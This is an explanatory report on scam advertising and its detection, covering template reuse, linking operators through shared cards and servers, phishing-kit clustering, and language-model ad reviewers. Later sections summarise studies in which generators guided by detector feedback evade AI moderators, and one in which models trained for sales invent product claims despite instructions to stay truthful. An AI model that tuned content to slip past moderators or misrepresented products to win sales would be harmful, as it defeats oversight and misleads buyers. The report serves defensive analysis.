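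However, these methods are much better at finding repeated text than varied text. If half of 10,000 scam advertisements were copied from familiar texts and half were freshly written, a phrase search that found 80% of the copies and 4% of the fresh ones would return 4,000 copies and 200 fresh texts. About 95% of the results would be copies. The high percentages for "Lidl Discount" and "no experience needed" come from this kind of search, so they show that many advertisements share the same words, but not that most scams do.

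A better test would group advertisements by something other than their wording and then check how similar the texts are. Corrons and colleagues came close to this by using destinations to identify scams. They repeatedly found the same domains behind almost the same text, sometimes under advertisers with no apparent connection. That is stronger evidence of reuse than a phrase search can give, but they do not report what share of the scams showed this pattern.

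Older research shows that operators could run malicious advertisements on a large scale without generative models. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) recorded advertising on the web for three months and found harmful advertisements affecting hundreds of top-ranking sites. *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) studied malicious advertisements that reach websites through ad exchanges, companies that fill the space a site sets aside for advertising. Site owners had to trust the exchanges to keep visitors safe. Both papers are useful as a historical baseline for the problem, but their figures cannot be compared with Gen's 30.99% to measure growth because they cover advertisements on independent websites, often with a focus on malware.

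A closer precedent is *Facebook and Instagram are failing to protect users from dodgy investment ads*, published by Which? in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot that could write ads. The British consumer organisation searched Meta's ad library with the research group Demos and found that repeat offenders could already keep posting dubious investment ads.

This evidence suggests that much of the turnover researchers can see comes from copied templates and new or hacked accounts. Nobody has measured how much of the unseen turnover comes from generated variants, though it could be a large share.

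### Why the operators persist

Meta told Indicator that the nudifier ads were another case of criminals adapting their tactics to get around moderation. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told the same publication that Meta has the technology to stop such ads before they run but would lose revenue if it did. Edwards told Engadget that the odd format of the Threads posts may help them escape detection. But he and Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes said Meta should be able to detect such campaigns anyway, and Beare thinks Meta has not made fixing the problem a priority.

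In the Austrian data, two phrases account for more than 80% of the subscription traps and three accounts placed 70% of them, yet Meta had removed only 4.5%. It had removed 78% of the job advertisements, which came from a large number of invented people, none of whom placed more than about 6%. These figures do not fit well with the idea that variation is the main thing that defeats review, because Meta should then remove the most repetitive campaigns first. The likeliest explanation for the subscription traps is that an IQ test with a hidden fee falls into a grey area of the rules. A better matching system would not help there, because Meta has to decide that an advertisement is forbidden before it can look for copies. The 11.8% removal rate for loan fraud is harder to explain because loan fraud is plainly criminal, although the researchers found only 805 examples.

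When Meta removes nine of ten identical advertisements, a difference in appearance cannot explain why the tenth survived. Gen also saw identical copies keep running after Meta had removed one, sometimes from the same advertiser. A few of these cases may have innocent explanations. Two advertisements that look the same in the library can lead to different pages, and Meta may avoid copying a verdict automatically because a wrong one would spread. Those explanations are less plausible when the advertiser has a long record of violations. The Tech Transparency Project cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta gave advertisers between eight and 32 automated strikes for financial fraud before banning them.

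Meta does penalize advertisers who repeat text. It had removed about four fifths of the investment and gambling advertisements in the Austrian sample, where it usually disabled the account or page as well, and an even larger share of the nudifier advertisements. But these penalties may come too late to matter. An operator who expects an advertisement to run for less than a day loses little when Meta removes it on the second day, and can open or buy another account. Such an operator can reuse the same text and doesn't need a language model to vary it.

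It is hard for outside researchers to judge how much variation helps advertisements evade review, because searches for known phrases and domains are most likely to miss the operators who vary their advertisements best. Lax enforcement is therefore the better explanation for many of the campaigns that researchers have found, but it may not be for those they have missed. Meta could reduce this uncertainty by publishing when it removed each advertisement, how many people had seen it by then, and how long identical copies stayed up afterwards.

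## Finding the operator behind the variants

Operators tend to reuse the accounts, payment cards, domains and servers behind their advertisements, so a platform can ignore the wording and look for advertisements that share these.

### Twenty advertisements and two cards

Suppose twenty advertisements for the fake investment scheme appear in one week, each from a different account. Some show a banker, others a retired couple or a rising chart, and no two are similar enough for content matching to connect them. But the platform has records of how each account paid and where each link leads.

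| Advertisements | Payment card | Hosting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A | Unrelated servers |
| 7–12 | A | New domains on one small server |
| 13–17 | B | New domains on the same small server |
| 18–20 | B | Unrelated servers |

Software can represent this as a *graph*, a set of points joined by links. Each advertisement, each card and the small server is a point, and a link joins an advertisement to whatever it used. The cards alone connect the advertisements into one group of 12 and another of 8. The server has links to both groups, so all 20 form one campaign. Advertisements 1 and 20 have nothing in common, but a path connects them through card A, the server and card B. Once a reviewer confirms that any of the 20 is a scam, the platform knows to examine the other 19 next.

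A link between accounts is stronger evidence of a common operator when fewer unrelated advertisers would share it. A payment card used by 12 supposedly separate accounts is strong evidence. A shared hosting company is very weak evidence if it serves 5% of a million advertisers, because 50,000 of them have that link.

### How platforms combine signals

In *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026), a study commissioned by the British communications regulator Ofcom, seven people who used to work on advertising safety at large platforms describe how this is done. Some details may be out of date because all seven had left those jobs, but companies rarely publish this kind of information.

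In the interviewees' experience, repeat offenders place most fraudulent advertisements, so much of the work is recognising someone the platform has already removed. Platforms compare a new account's internet address, device, payment details and email address pattern with those of removed accounts. They are most confident that the same person is behind both accounts when the device, internet address or payment details match.

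Even so, the interviewees stressed that "one signal is never enough". People move house and get a new internet address, families run a business from several places, and any company can change its payment card. Platforms also want new businesses to advertise, so they usually wait until an account posts something before judging it, and some wait for users to complain. When the evidence is inconclusive, a platform can limit how much the account posts, monitor it, or ask the advertiser to prove its identity again. Freezing payments usually requires stronger evidence.

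### Adding up weak signals

A signal that is nearly useless for judging one account can become strong evidence when many connected accounts share it. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) tested this at Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company where they both work. They studied discount-code abuse and the use of stolen credit cards, not advertising.

They argue that organised fraudsters who operate on a large scale cannot both keep their costs low and spread the proceeds among many recipients. Fake accounts get cheaper in bulk, but every extra merchant account needs its own identity check, and every extra money mule (a person who moves money for criminals) has to be recruited. Most fraudsters therefore send the money from many fake accounts to a few recipients.

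In one case from 2025, fraudsters opened thousands of passenger accounts and used discount codes to pay for fictitious trips with drivers who were in on the scheme. Using a code is poor evidence by itself, because only about 16% of the passengers who used one on a given day were confirmed fraudsters. He and Loh therefore scored the drivers instead, according to how many of their trips involved a code:

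z = (p̃ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / t).

Here t is the driver's number of trips and p is the share of all trips that involved a code. The driver's own share, p̃, includes a correction for drivers with few trips:

p̃ = (s + Mp) / (t + M),

where s is the number of the driver's trips with a code and M is the average number of trips per driver. Say that p is 5% and M is 50. A driver with only two trips, both with a code, has a p̃ of 8.7% and a score of 0.2, so the method ignores what may be a coincidence. A driver with 200 trips, 180 of them with a code, has a p̃ of 73% and a score of 44. In quiet periods, no score in He and Loh's data exceeded about 30, and they recommend a cutoff of 40.

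On one day at the height of the attack, a cutoff of 10 flagged 84 drivers and 3,650 of their passengers. Of those passengers, 91% were confirmed fraudsters, and the group included more than 99% of all known fraudsters. Raising the cutoff to 40 increased precision to almost 94% but lowered recall to about 90%. Grab's analysts had a few dozen drivers to investigate, compared with more than 20,000 passengers if they had followed up every use of a code.

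He and Loh believe they can publish the method safely, because fraudsters can evade it only by recruiting more recipients or mixing in honest customers, and both reduce profits. They expect it to work less well against small-scale fraud, or where criminals can cash out through loosely regulated cryptocurrency services. An advertising platform could score cards, domains or servers in the same way, but the evidence would probably be weaker, because a card that pays for advertisements is easier to replace than an account that receives the proceeds.

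Timing can also connect accounts that share nothing else. CopyCatch, an earlier method that He and Loh cite, found groups of Facebook accounts that acted in lockstep. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) first measures how far overall activity in each time interval departs from normal, then looks for accounts that recur. This method is meant to supplement evidence from content and devices, since honest shops also start advertising at the same time before a holiday.

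### Recognising a phishing kit by its code

Pages that look different may run the same code if they come from the same phishing kit. For *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities*, Nahapetyan, Khare and colleagues (2025) visited reported phishing pages over about 17 months, using a modified browser that recorded which built-in functions each page used, such as those for playing sounds or intercepting keystrokes. They then compared these lists using Jaccard similarity, which averaged 98.6% for pages from the same kit and 15.9% for pages from different kits.

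In this way they sorted 434,050 pages into 11,377 clusters. One cluster contained 487 pages in Japanese, English and German designed to get people to call a scammer. The phone numbers and error messages varied, but the pages shared at least 57 browser functions. An investigator could start with this one cluster instead of 487 separate pages.

To check the method, the researchers used 4,562 pages whose operators had left a copy of the kit on the server. These came from 548 families of kits, and the clustering scored 97%. That is not the percentage of pages in the right cluster. It is the Fowlkes–Mallows index,

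FMI = √(precision × recall),

calculated over pairs of pages. Precision here is the share of pairs placed together that really came from the same kit, and recall is the share of same-kit pairs that ended up together.

Counting pairs gives large kits disproportionate weight. One kit imitating the bank Wells Fargo accounted for 1,073 of the pages, which form about 575,000 pairs, while the next most common kit had 104 pages and about 5,400 pairs. When Nahapetyan and colleagues reduced the Wells Fargo kit to 104 pages, the score fell to 69%. A second measure, which checks whether each cluster contains a single kit and each kit stays in a single cluster, was about 90% both times. The method works, but 97% is too optimistic for a typical mixture of kits.

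Clustering also needs pages that run enough code in the browser. The researchers collected data from 1.33 million addresses, and about two thirds ran too little to be clustered, so simple pages escape. More elaborate pages are easier to recognise, partly because code for detecting crawlers makes a kit more distinctive. Criminals have noticed this, and the makers of one kit, Tycoon 2FA, removed a bot check that defenders were using to identify it.

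Pages in a cluster appear to share a tool, but several criminals may have bought the same one. If the tool is a phishing kit, the platform can still block all the pages, since legitimate businesses don't use phishing kits. But it needs further evidence, such as a shared payment card, before it can attribute the pages to one operator. The shared code may even come from a legitimate product. Ten of the clusters had an unusual function in common only because their pages were built with Google Sheets.

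### Starting from a blocked page

A cloaked page may give a crawler no useful code. *PhishLumos*, from the same team as the PhishParrot crawler, treats this obstruction as a reason to investigate. If an address returns an error or redirects to an unrelated well-known site, language models look up the history of its domain, server and security certificate. In one example, a page showed no sign of imitating a brand, but its server had hosted a confirmed phishing site weeks earlier.

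The system then drafts several rules that might describe the whole campaign, tests each on a small sample of past scans, and keeps the best ones. For one campaign, the rule flagged any page on a particular server that refused access to the scanner. Another campaign kept moving between servers, so its rule looked for a pattern in the domain names across the larger network those servers belonged to. That rule found 4,118 addresses.

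The researchers tested the system on 103 campaigns with 6,020 addresses, which Japan's national computer emergency team had verified by hand between January 2023 and March 2025. An automated scanner could not retrieve the phishing content from 77% of these addresses. Given a single address from a campaign, the system wrote rules that covered an average of 93.0% of the campaign's known addresses, with a median of 100%. When it drafted only one rule and did not test it, the median fell to 2.2%. A typical investigation took about a minute and cost roughly 25 cents.

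The reported median lead time over the emergency team's confirmation of an address was 192.8 hours, or about eight days. But the language model used in the experiment is dated April 2025, after the last campaign, so the researchers must have reconstructed the lead time from old records. A live system might do worse, because it would have fewer records to search in a campaign's first hours.

The rules wrongly flagged one of 1,000 harmless addresses, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The 1,000 addresses belonged to established companies and popular websites, which seldom share a server with criminals. Small shops on cheap shared hosting would be a much harder test. The rules also found 77,391 addresses that were not in the original data, and at least one of 90 security products later flagged 80.5% of them. The other 15,070 may be scams that all 90 products missed, or legitimate sites that share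 a server with scams. The researchers found no top-ranking websites among the new addresses, but some could still be small legitimate sites.

### Fake reviews from real accounts

Product reviews pose a similar problem, because an operator can have a language model write every fake review differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings*, tested a detector called FraudSquad on simulated attacks of this kind. They had each of three language models write about 2,500 positive reviews for 500 poorly rated Amazon products. To simulate hijacked accounts, they added the reviews to real Amazon data under existing accounts, with only two fake reviews per account.

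FraudSquad links reviews by the same account, and reviews of the same product that have the same rating or appeared in the same month. It also computes an embedding of each review's text. After training on 1% of the reviews, it achieved 89% to 92% precision and 96% to 99% recall, depending on which model had written the fakes. The researchers flagged the most suspicious 3% of reviews, but only 2.8% of all reviews were fake, so even a perfect detector would have reached only about 93% precision. Earlier graph-based detectors that used hand-made features instead of embeddings had 22% to 78% precision.

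The simulation probably made the task easier, because every fake review gave five stars, followed the same instructions and appeared within five days of the product's first real review. On real Yelp hotel reviews written before chatbots, FraudSquad had 34% precision and 38% recall. Those figures treat the decisions of Yelp's own filter as correct, though those decisions may be wrong or hard to reproduce.

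Liu and colleagues also found that the text alone worked reasonably well and that the links helped most with reviews written by people. Their results therefore support combining text and links over ignoring the text. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) reports a similar result for fake reviewer profiles. Against one kind of AI-written attack, a detector that combined links, timing and text scored 10.9 percentage points higher than the best text-only detector on F1, a measure that balances precision and recall.

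### Where the links break or mislead

The operator of the twenty advertisements could have used twenty prepaid cards and twenty unrelated servers. The graph would then have had no links between the advertisements, and the platform would have had to go back to judging each one by its content. Gurley and Allen's interviewees criticised platforms for accepting payment methods that a fraudster can use once and throw away. Refusing these payment methods would make each new account more expensive, but would also turn away some honest customers.

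A stolen account's links lead to an honest person rather than the operator. One interviewee described a local politician who had approval to run political advertisements and abandoned the account after the campaign. A fraudster who takes over such an account gains its approval, history and perhaps a working payment card. Instead of relying on links, the platform has to look for sudden changes in device, location or spending. Banning the account punishes the victim. A rented account may likewise connect a scam to the reseller's honest clients.

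Honest businesses can also have a real connection to a fraudster without knowing it. According to Gurley and Allen, a small company may get flagged because a consultant who helps manage its account has placed fraudulent advertisements elsewhere. A large advertiser with 50 administrators can still look normal if one of them is bad, but at a company with two administrators, the consultant is half of them. If an agency manages 200 honest advertisers and one scam, a platform that bans all of the agency's clients bans 200 honest businesses. It is therefore safer to use links to choose which accounts to review than to ban accounts because of them. At Grab, an analyst checks the flagged accounts before blocking any, and customers can appeal.

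Smaller platforms often lack the data to draw the graph. Google and Meta run their own advertising systems, so they can see an advertiser's devices, payments and full history. A smaller site that fills its ad space through outside networks gets only the data those networks pass on, which may be just a reseller's name. When scams arrive through a large reseller, the site can complain or block the reseller, but blocking also removes honest advertisements and perhaps much of the site's income. The site can also hire a specialist firm, but that firm may not collect the necessary data. The interviewees suggested that ad networks publish standard lists of their buyers so that sites could block individual advertisers.

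### What banks and other platforms could add

The account that receives the victims' money is probably the hardest part of the scheme to replace, but the platform that ran the advertisement, even a large one, usually never sees it. He and Loh cite an earlier study of email spam, which found that a handful of banks processed the vast majority of purchases and were far harder to replace than domains or servers. The victim's bank sees where the money went but not which advertisement led to the payment.

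If ten people tell their banks that they sent money to the same account after visiting the same investment site, the banks could pass the site's address to the platform. The platform could find the advertisement that linked to it and then follow the cards and the server to the other nineteen. It could also warn the banks about the receiving account so they could delay further transfers. Sharing between platforms would also help, because an operator banned from one can use the same card on another. Some of Gurley and Allen's interviewees wanted companies to share more data about who buys advertising and which buyers others have identified as malicious.

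The main objection is privacy. Payment records can reveal a person's health, religion or politics, and most of the people in a large shared database would have nothing to do with fraud. Replacing card numbers with codes offers limited protection, because a computer can try every possible card number. Mistakes would also spread. The small company with the wrong consultant might lose its advertising account on several platforms and then have trouble with its bank, without ever learning who had flagged it.

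Companies could reduce these risks by sharing only details tied to confirmed fraud, deleting them after a fixed period and giving the people affected a way to appeal. These limits would also make sharing less useful, because the weak signals that worked well at Grab would stay inside each company. The case for sharing is strongest for receiving accounts that several victims have reported independently, since the evidence is good and few innocent people would be exposed. It is much weaker for suspicions about advertisers, which are often wrong and would affect far more people.

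## Language-model reviewers and evasion tuned to their decisions

When a platform cannot link a new advertisement to a known card, server or account, it has to judge the advertisement by its content. Google now gives some of this work to large language models, which can check an advertisement against the written policy.

A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples, so it may not recognise a scam that looks unlike them. A language model can apply the rule itself, such as a ban on promising implausible returns. It can recognise that "Earn 10% every week from home" and "Make one small deposit and quit your job by Christmas" both break that rule, though they have no words in common. It can also tell 10% a week from 10% a year, even though the two offers might have very similar embeddings. Language models need a lot of computing power, so Google has its model review only one representative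 of each cluster, as Qiao and colleagues described.

Language models are also quicker to update than conventional classifiers. To teach a classifier about a new kind of scam, a company has to collect and label examples, then retrain and test the classifier, while the scam keeps running. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, describe a faster method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model judges an advertisement, software looks up similar examples with known verdicts and shows them to the model, along with some reasoning. Once staff add examples of a new scam, the model can use them without retraining, and Google could start enforcing against a new pattern within days. The written descriptions that Luo and colleagues used to check images have much the same advantage.

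The lookup still depends on similarity, so it may retrieve unhelpful examples for a newly written variant. An example stored with the wrong verdict could also lead the model to misjudge honest advertisements that resemble it.

### When the style or the generator changes

Some of the best evidence on how detectors handle rewording comes from work on recognising advertisements that a language model has written into a chatbot's answers. These advertisements need not be fraudulent, but the detector's task is similar because the wording changes while the purpose stays the same.

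Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained seven detectors on a public collection of such answers. The original test set had 1,904 answers with an advertisement and 4,316 without. The researchers then made nine new versions of the advertisements by changing the style, the language models that wrote them, or both. The new styles were open or covert, and appealed to either emotion or reason. The table shows each detector's recall on the original test set and on the new set where its recall was lowest.

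| Detector | Original set | Hardest new set |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, marking individual words | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| BERT, marking individual words | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, judging pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, judging pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine | 81.2% | 50.8% |

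On the original set, six of the seven detectors found more than 90% of the advertisements, and a company might have picked the random forest because it is cheap to run. On the hardest new set, the random forest missed more than half of the advertisements. A good score on familiar material is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform once advertisers change their style.

The two most robust detectors had been trained to mark exactly which words belonged to the advertisement. This training task seems to have mattered a good deal, since a closely related ModernBERT model that judged pairs of sentences did much worse. Covert advertisements were harder to find than open ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 26. A change of style can also make advertisements easier to detect, since openly emotional ones were often easier to find than those used to train the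 detectors.

The 98.8% figure may overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers changed the style but kept the same products and surrounding answers. A detector that had learned to notice a product name inserted into an answer could do well regardless of style. The simulated advertisers also had to guess which styles would work, without seeing any of the detectors' decisions.

In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a collection that included original and reworded scam messages, which are closer to what platforms have to catch. The rewording changed the tone but kept the offer. In one example from their training data, a reworded fake job offer kept the same salary and email address.

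Given a few examples but no special training, GPT-3.5 Turbo classified 78% of the messages correctly, Claude 3 Haiku 70%, and the small open model LLaMA 3.1 8B 59%. The researchers then trained the small model on 20,000 messages, a third of which were reworded scams, and its accuracy rose to 87%. Accuracy reached 90% when four conventional classifiers judged each message first and the language model decided only the cases on which they disagreed. This arrangement also cut processing time by 57%.

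All three language models are several generations old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of the training examples may hold up longer. After training, a simple classifier that gives each message the label of the most similar ones it has seen scored 86%, almost as high as the language model. But the same research group produced the training messages and the test set, so both were probably reworded in similar ways, and a scammer with a new approach might evade detection more often.

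The combined system caught 98% of loan scams and 97% of other financial scams, but only 73% of romance scams, which manipulate the victim's feelings and may not mention money until much later. Evidence besides the text helps with such messages. In one test in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), rewriting bots' posts lowered a text-based detector's score from 0.84 to 0.79 (random guessing scores 0.5), while a detector based on account behaviour stayed at 0.98 because it did not use the text.

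### What repeated attempts gain

A reviewer that stops 95% of attempts may still be weak against an operator who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, five attempts give a chance of

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

that at least one gets through, and fifty attempts give 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. If every variant shares the fate of the first, the chance remains 5% however many the operator submits.

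Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that a reviewer fully understands nine schemes out of ten and catches every version of them, but is unsure about the tenth and passes half its versions. A single attempt at a randomly chosen scheme still has a 5% chance of passing. Five attempts at that scheme raise the chance that at least one passes to 9.7%. More attempts hardly help, because the operator has only a 10% chance of having chosen the scheme that confuses the reviewer.

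Reviewers need to be consistent as well as accurate. Wallace and colleagues, who work on advertising safety at Google, write that bad advertisers exploit inconsistent decisions by creating several similar advertisements in the hope that some will get through. If two reviewers both have an error rate of 5%, the one that treats all versions of a message alike is much harder to evade by submitting variants.

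An operator who learns from rejections can do better than one who merely repeats. The last column of this table assumes that each rejection teaches the operator enough to raise the chance of the next attempt by five percentage points, up to a limit of 50%. (The rate of learning is invented.)

| Attempts | All share one fate | Independent | Learning from rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
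| 5 | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 97% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |

With fifty attempts, both the repeater and the learner will probably get something through, but their results differ more afterwards. If each submits another 1,000 advertisements, the repeater can expect about 50 to pass and the learner about 500, because the learner now knows what the reviewer tends to accept. Learning can also help an operator whose scheme the reviewer already understands. Submitting fifty more versions of that scheme gains nothing, but the operator may learn from the rejections to try a different one.

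### Adapting to a known rule

*Strategic classification* is the theory of how people change their behaviour to satisfy a rule used to judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might want to count the books in each applicant's home. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads, and the count no longer predicts much about how well a child will do.

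The theory describes a game with two players, a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f that gives every item either +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. The Contestant starts with an item x and may change it into another item y, at a cost c(x, y). The Contestant chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

The Contestant gains 2 if its item is accepted instead of rejected, so it alters the item only if doing so subtracts less than 2 from its payoff. The Jury wants its decision on the altered item to match the correct decision on the original, so it should choose a rule that accounts for the changes the Contestant will make.

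Suppose a platform gives advertisers a trust score and accepts those with at least 60 points. Without manipulation, all honest advertisers would score above 60 and all fraudulent ones below. Acceptance is worth $200 to each advertiser and every extra point costs $10, so nobody will buy more than 20 points. A fraudster with 45 points spends $150 and is accepted. If the platform raises the threshold to 80, every fraudster would have to spend more than $200 to reach it, so none will. But an honest advertiser with 65 points now has to spend $150 to be accepted.

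If the price of a point falls to $1, an advertiser can afford 200 points, and no threshold on a 100-point scale will keep fraudsters out. Generative AI has made changing an ad's wording cheaper in roughly this way. It has lowered the price of a new bank account or a well-aged advertising account much less, so rules based on those can still separate fraudsters from honest advertisers. A rule about wording can also remain effective if complying with it would lose the operator customers, as it would if the fake investment scheme had to stop promising implausible returns.

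Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each part of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, would defeat the message's purpose. A classifier that took these losses into account beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimates were somewhat wrong. The researchers also proved that the Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule when the costs have a fairly simple structure, as in the trust-score example. For costs in general, even finding a rule that comes close is computationally intractable.

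The theory usually assumes that people know the rule. A scammer does not know exactly how a platform's reviewer decides, but can learn a lot by submitting advertisements and seeing which are approved.

### Generators that learn from a detector

In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of using a detector's decisions to guide a generator. They entered a competition on advertisements in chatbot answers, which had one contest for writing hard-to-detect advertisements and another for detecting them.

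The team's first detector scored about 98% on examples held back from its own training collection, but recognised only about 35% of the advertisements that the team's generator wrote. After training on more varied and difficult examples, the strongest detector recognised about 92%. The researchers then used that detector's feedback to guide the generator, and the detector's success rate fell to between 46% and 62%, depending on the set-up. The evasion also worked against detectors that had given no feedback, one of which fell from 87% to 54% in one version of the experiment.

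The competition's organisers checked the team's advertisements with their own detector, which the team had never seen. The detector found 86% of them, compared with 99.6% of those from a basic generator. The advertisements lost part of their advantage against this unfamiliar detector, perhaps because the team's own detectors had similar training data and so shared weaknesses. The team's strongest detector also had trouble with unfamiliar material. On the organisers' detection test, 94.5% of what it flagged was advertising, but it found only 48% of the advertisements.

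The experiment used synthetic data and small detectors, and the advertisements were for ordinary products. Kim and colleagues also note that an advertisement that fools a detector may still be obvious to a person. That would not hinder a scammer, whose offer has to be clear to the victim.

Large language models can also be evaded. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that seven leading models missed an average of 38% of a set of forbidden Chinese-language texts, and 80% after twelve rounds of automated rewriting guided by feedback. The original texts had all already got past a platform's moderation, so 38% is not a typical miss rate. The study also did not measure false positives, so a model that missed fewer texts may just have flagged more texts of every kind, including honest ones.

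### Models tuned for sales

Even without trying to fool a reviewer, an advertiser who tunes a model for sales can end up with claims that break the rules. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions. Another model played 20 customers, who were shown pairs of pitches and chose the one they preferred from each pair. El and Zou trained the two models on the winning pitches, and in a second version also on the customers' comments, then tested them on 1,024 new products.

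The writers had instructions to stay truthful, but both made more claims that the product description did not support. In one case, the original model did not mention a watch case's material, while the version trained on comments described the case as soft silicone, which was not in the description.

| Model and training | Extra wins against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
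| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 6.3 points | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 5.9 points | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.1 points | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 0.5 points | 1.27% |

(Extra wins are percentage points above the 50% that two equally good writers would each get.)

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. With Qwen, misrepresentation rose most in relative terms where sales hardly improved. The experiment therefore shows that training for sales can make a model less truthful, but it does not establish that lying causes the increase in sales.

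El and Zou also tested the pitches on people, who preferred those from the Llama version trained on comments to those from the untrained version in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%). The researchers ran similar experiments with election messages and social media posts, and harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons across the three settings. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

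An advertiser may not know what its own variants claim. Meta's advertising tool turned a Reuters reporter's question about weekly earnings into a promise. An advertiser that tests thousands of versions and keeps those that sell best could keep a few false claims without anyone deciding to lie. If the platform's reviewer also filters the versions, the false claims that remain will tend to be ones the reviewer cannot recognise.

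### Evidence from real platforms

All of these training experiments took place in laboratories, but the texts that Jian and colleagues started from show that people reword forbidden messages to get past review on real platforms. The researchers collected 5,002 texts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms, where users had reported them after moderation missed them. The texts include gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that tries to lure people to another service. The remark by Wallace and colleagues about near-identical submissions is further evidence, from inside an advertising platform.

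Neither source establishes how much the operators learned from earlier rejections, or whether they used AI to learn from them. A version that succeeds after twenty failures may be the result of learning or luck.

A platform could use its own records to tell whether an operator is learning or only repeating. If the operator is learning, its pass rate should rise over time instead of staying flat, and its changes should follow the reasons the platform gave for each rejection. The platform would first have to link the attempts to one operator, using the cards, devices and servers described earlier. It would also need to compare them with the attempts of honest advertisers, whose pass rates should also rise as they correct their mistakes.

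### Scams that break no written rule

A reviewer can apply a policy perfectly and still approve a scam if the policy does not cover it. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people in that country, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation described by Reuters. These included fake concert tickets, 80% discounts on a designer brand, and job advertisements from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies.

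The police chose the examples, so the 23% does not apply to scams in general. But even a model that enforced Meta's written rules perfectly would have left about 112 of these 146 running. More variants or better disguises would not have helped the operators of those 112, because the rules already allowed the first version.

In April 2025, Meta's staff also discovered $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account posing as Canada's prime minister, and noted internally that the existing rules would not have caught it. Meta's spokesman said the company had removed the advertisements for other reasons.

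A platform could write broader rules, such as a ban on offers that are too good to be true, and a language model could apply them more sensibly than a keyword filter. But some shops do sell old stock at 80% off. Telling a clearance sale from a fraud requires information about whether the shop has the goods, and judging an offer of concert tickets requires information about whether the concert exists and the seller has seats. An advertisement seldom contains that information. If the platform relies on the model's overall judgment instead, honest advertisers will find it harder to know in advance what the rule allows.

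### Telling advertisers less

The simplest way to slow down someone who is learning to evade review is to give fewer details about each rejection, but honest advertisers learn from the same details. Suppose an advertisement makes ten claims and one breaks a rule. If the platform names the claim, the advertiser can fix the problem with one edit, but otherwise an advertiser who removes the claims one at a time needs five or six attempts on average. Scammers and honest shops face the same delay, but a scammer can use what it learns on many accounts, while a shop may have only one advertisement to run.

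Google's systems now tell advertisers about violations while they are still writing their ads, according to Communicate Online's *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025*. This spares an honest business a rejection, but might also let a scammer test wording without submitting it. Google says the same system can stop advertisers with bad intent as they create content. The feature's safety probably depends on whether Google keeps abandoned drafts and counts them as attempts.

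Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule itself secret is not a robust solution either, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that secrecy can even make decisions less accurate. They define the "price of opacity" as the difference in error between a hidden rule and a published one, and give a condition under which the hidden rule does worse.

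In the trust-score example, the platform raised its threshold from 60 to 80 because it expected honest advertisers to pay for the extra points. If it keeps the new threshold secret, an honest advertiser with 65 points may believe that 65 is enough, do nothing and get rejected.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a rule that changes over time. People cannot see the current version, so they adapt to an average of past versions, with older ones counting for less. If each version counts γ times as much as the one after it, hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or about ten when γ = 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same item.

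These worst-case results assume that people know the past rules in full and that a perfect rule exists. They undermine the idea that secrecy is always safer, but they do not mean that Google should publish its models, because an advertising platform never publishes its classifiers and many scammers know only a few of its decisions.

Keeping the decision rule secret can also be unfair. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) summarises an earlier study in which people could learn about a hidden rule only from past decisions, and groups that saw different decisions got unequal results. On an advertising platform, a professional scammer may have seen hundreds of decisions, while a new bakery may not have seen any.

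### Limiting, delaying and varying decisions

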